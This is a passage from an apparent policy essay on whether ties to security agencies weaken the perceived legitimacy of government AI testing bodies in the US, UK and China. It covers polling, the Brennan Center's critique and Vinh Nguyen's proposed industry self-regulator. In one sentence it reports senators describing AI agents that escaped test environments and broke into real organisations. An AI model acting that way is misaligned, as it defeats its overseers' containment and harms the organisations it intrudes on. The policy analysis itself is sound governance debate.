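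Even the closest ally cannot count on access to American companies' new models, which were reportedly withheld from UK AISI in September 2026. Cooperation would be popular with American voters. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted the United States to work with a large group of allies on AI. Only 19% of Republicans preferred working alone.

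China is not a member of the network. In February 2025, Chinese research bodies launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. That month, after several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot on official devices, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicizing technology. Chinese officials could easily make the same accusation against the American testing centre, since most of the models in its published evaluations are Chinese.

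The distrust is mutual. China's 2023 rules on generative AI were issued by seven bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Few Western governments would accept a Chinese safety certificate without checking it. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in the United States trusted China's government, military and technology companies significantly less than those who did them in China.

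Each side would most easily accept test results it can reproduce. Z.ai and DeepSeek release their models for anyone to download, so Chinese laboratories can repeat an American test of them if they know the method and the questions. They cannot check a classified score for a closed American model. This would be a serious obstacle to the G-20 agreement that Andy Burnham proposed, because China would have little reason to limit its own models based on an NSA result it could not examine.

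### Do security ties destroy legitimacy?

Critics of close ties could put their case in four premises:

1. People accept an overseer's findings only if they think it is impartial and open to checking.
2. People think security agencies are partial and secretive.
3. When an overseer has ties to such an agency, people come to think the same of the overseer.
4. Nothing that the ties bring makes up for this.

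If all four are true, security ties destroy an overseer's perceived legitimacy. The first has some support, since 89% of adults in Verasight's poll wanted independent review of the most powerful systems and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety tests. But people may like openness without rejecting an overseer that lacks it. Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI, although earlier research had found such a link for genetically modified food. Most of the public will never read a test report. AI researchers and developers matter more in practice, because they can refuse to work for an overseer or to give it their models.

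The second premise is roughly true of those researchers but much less true of the public, which is divided about the NSA and the Pentagon. The third is plausible but has little evidence to support it. NIST's curves came under suspicion because of the NSA. Yet in 2020, seven years after the Snowden revelations, most of the few AI professionals who rated NIST still liked it. They were not cryptographers, who had more reason to be angry, but their answers suggest that a civilian body can keep people's goodwill despite an embarrassing tie to a security agency.

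Supporters of close ties reject the fourth premise. They can argue that involving security agencies shows that a government takes the danger seriously, brings in money and skilled staff, and wins over politicians who would oppose a body concerned with bias or social harm. Britain's Treasury did group its extra £120 million for UK AISI with cyber defence. In October 2026 two US senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, jointly asked the administration for a stronger American testing centre. They described incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

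That letter is good evidence that security risks can unite the parties, but weaker evidence that they would support giving security agencies control. Cantwell and Rounds wanted CAISSI to lead on standards, and wanted universities and other independent organisations to test models too. They gave the NSA a supporting role, helping to develop standards for defensive tools. Voters divided sharply by party over a dispute that centred on the Pentagon.

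Ties to security agencies probably make AI researchers trust an overseer somewhat less, but make legislators and people who worry about China somewhat more likely to support it. Secrecy seems more damaging than the ties themselves, because it gives even sympathetic people no reason to believe the overseer's results.

### A different reason for distrust

Some critics distrust American oversight because they think the security agencies are too weak, rather than too powerful. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticised the June executive order partly for this reason in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the tests, had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader. The NSA had kept most of its budget but had undergone what the Brennan Center called a "politically motivated purge of its leadership". The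 Treasury knew about banking but lacked the expertise to lead on AI.

The Brennan Center also asked who would have the final say if officials and a developer still disagreed after 30 days, and who else could influence decisions. David Sacks had left his White House post in March, but according to press reports, he delayed the order until its review period was shortened. Some AI developers had given money to Trump or to projects connected to him while lobbying for exemptions.

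By October the Commerce Department was running the reviews, which at least partly answered the question about staffing. The other questions remain open while the framework is secret. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and a clear leadership structure, and notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. Such a law would give the public more of a say and protect testers from both a president's friends and the intelligence agencies. But passing a law takes time, and agencies have to test new models in the meantime.

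### Nguyen's self-regulator

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, proposes a scheme that would not have to wait for Congress. Nguyen expects the six companies that signed the September accord to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its own members. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Jay Clayton, who chairs the president's AI task force, dealt with that body when he led the SEC.

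Nguyen accepts that nobody would trust six companies to define safety for themselves. The organisation would therefore admit other members to advise on standards, including hospitals and financial firms that use frontier AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies ignored their advice, these members could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer named by the task force. Allied bodies such as UK AISI would have a forum to take part and comment.

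The security agencies would have what Nguyen calls a "national security bridge". A national laboratory or federally funded research centre, such as Sandia or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would help the organisation decide what to measure. It might ask for tests of whether a model can piece together classified information. Civil society groups would nominate one organisation to explain which harms they considered worst, such as dangers to children or AI agents that violate people's privacy.

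This is better for legitimacy than the classified process because more people would have a say and members could complain in public. Officials would also pass their concerns through a laboratory with its own technical reputation, so outsiders could more easily see what the agencies had asked for, provided the laboratory published it.

The two channels are unequal, however, because the security side would have a laboratory able to test frontier models, while civil society would have one organisation that could only offer its opinion. A task force led by the Director of National Intelligence would choose who hears appeals, which would not reassure a member complaining about the intelligence agencies. The comparison with financial self-regulation also makes the plan look stronger than it is. Most American stockbrokers have to join their self-regulator by law, and the SEC must approve its main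 rules, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body if membership became inconvenient. Nguyen does expect the task force to consider whether the government needs legal powers over the organisation.

The companies' own reputation may be the biggest problem. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. A visible link to a government laboratory could make Nguyen's organisation more believable to the first group, even if they have doubts about the NSA.
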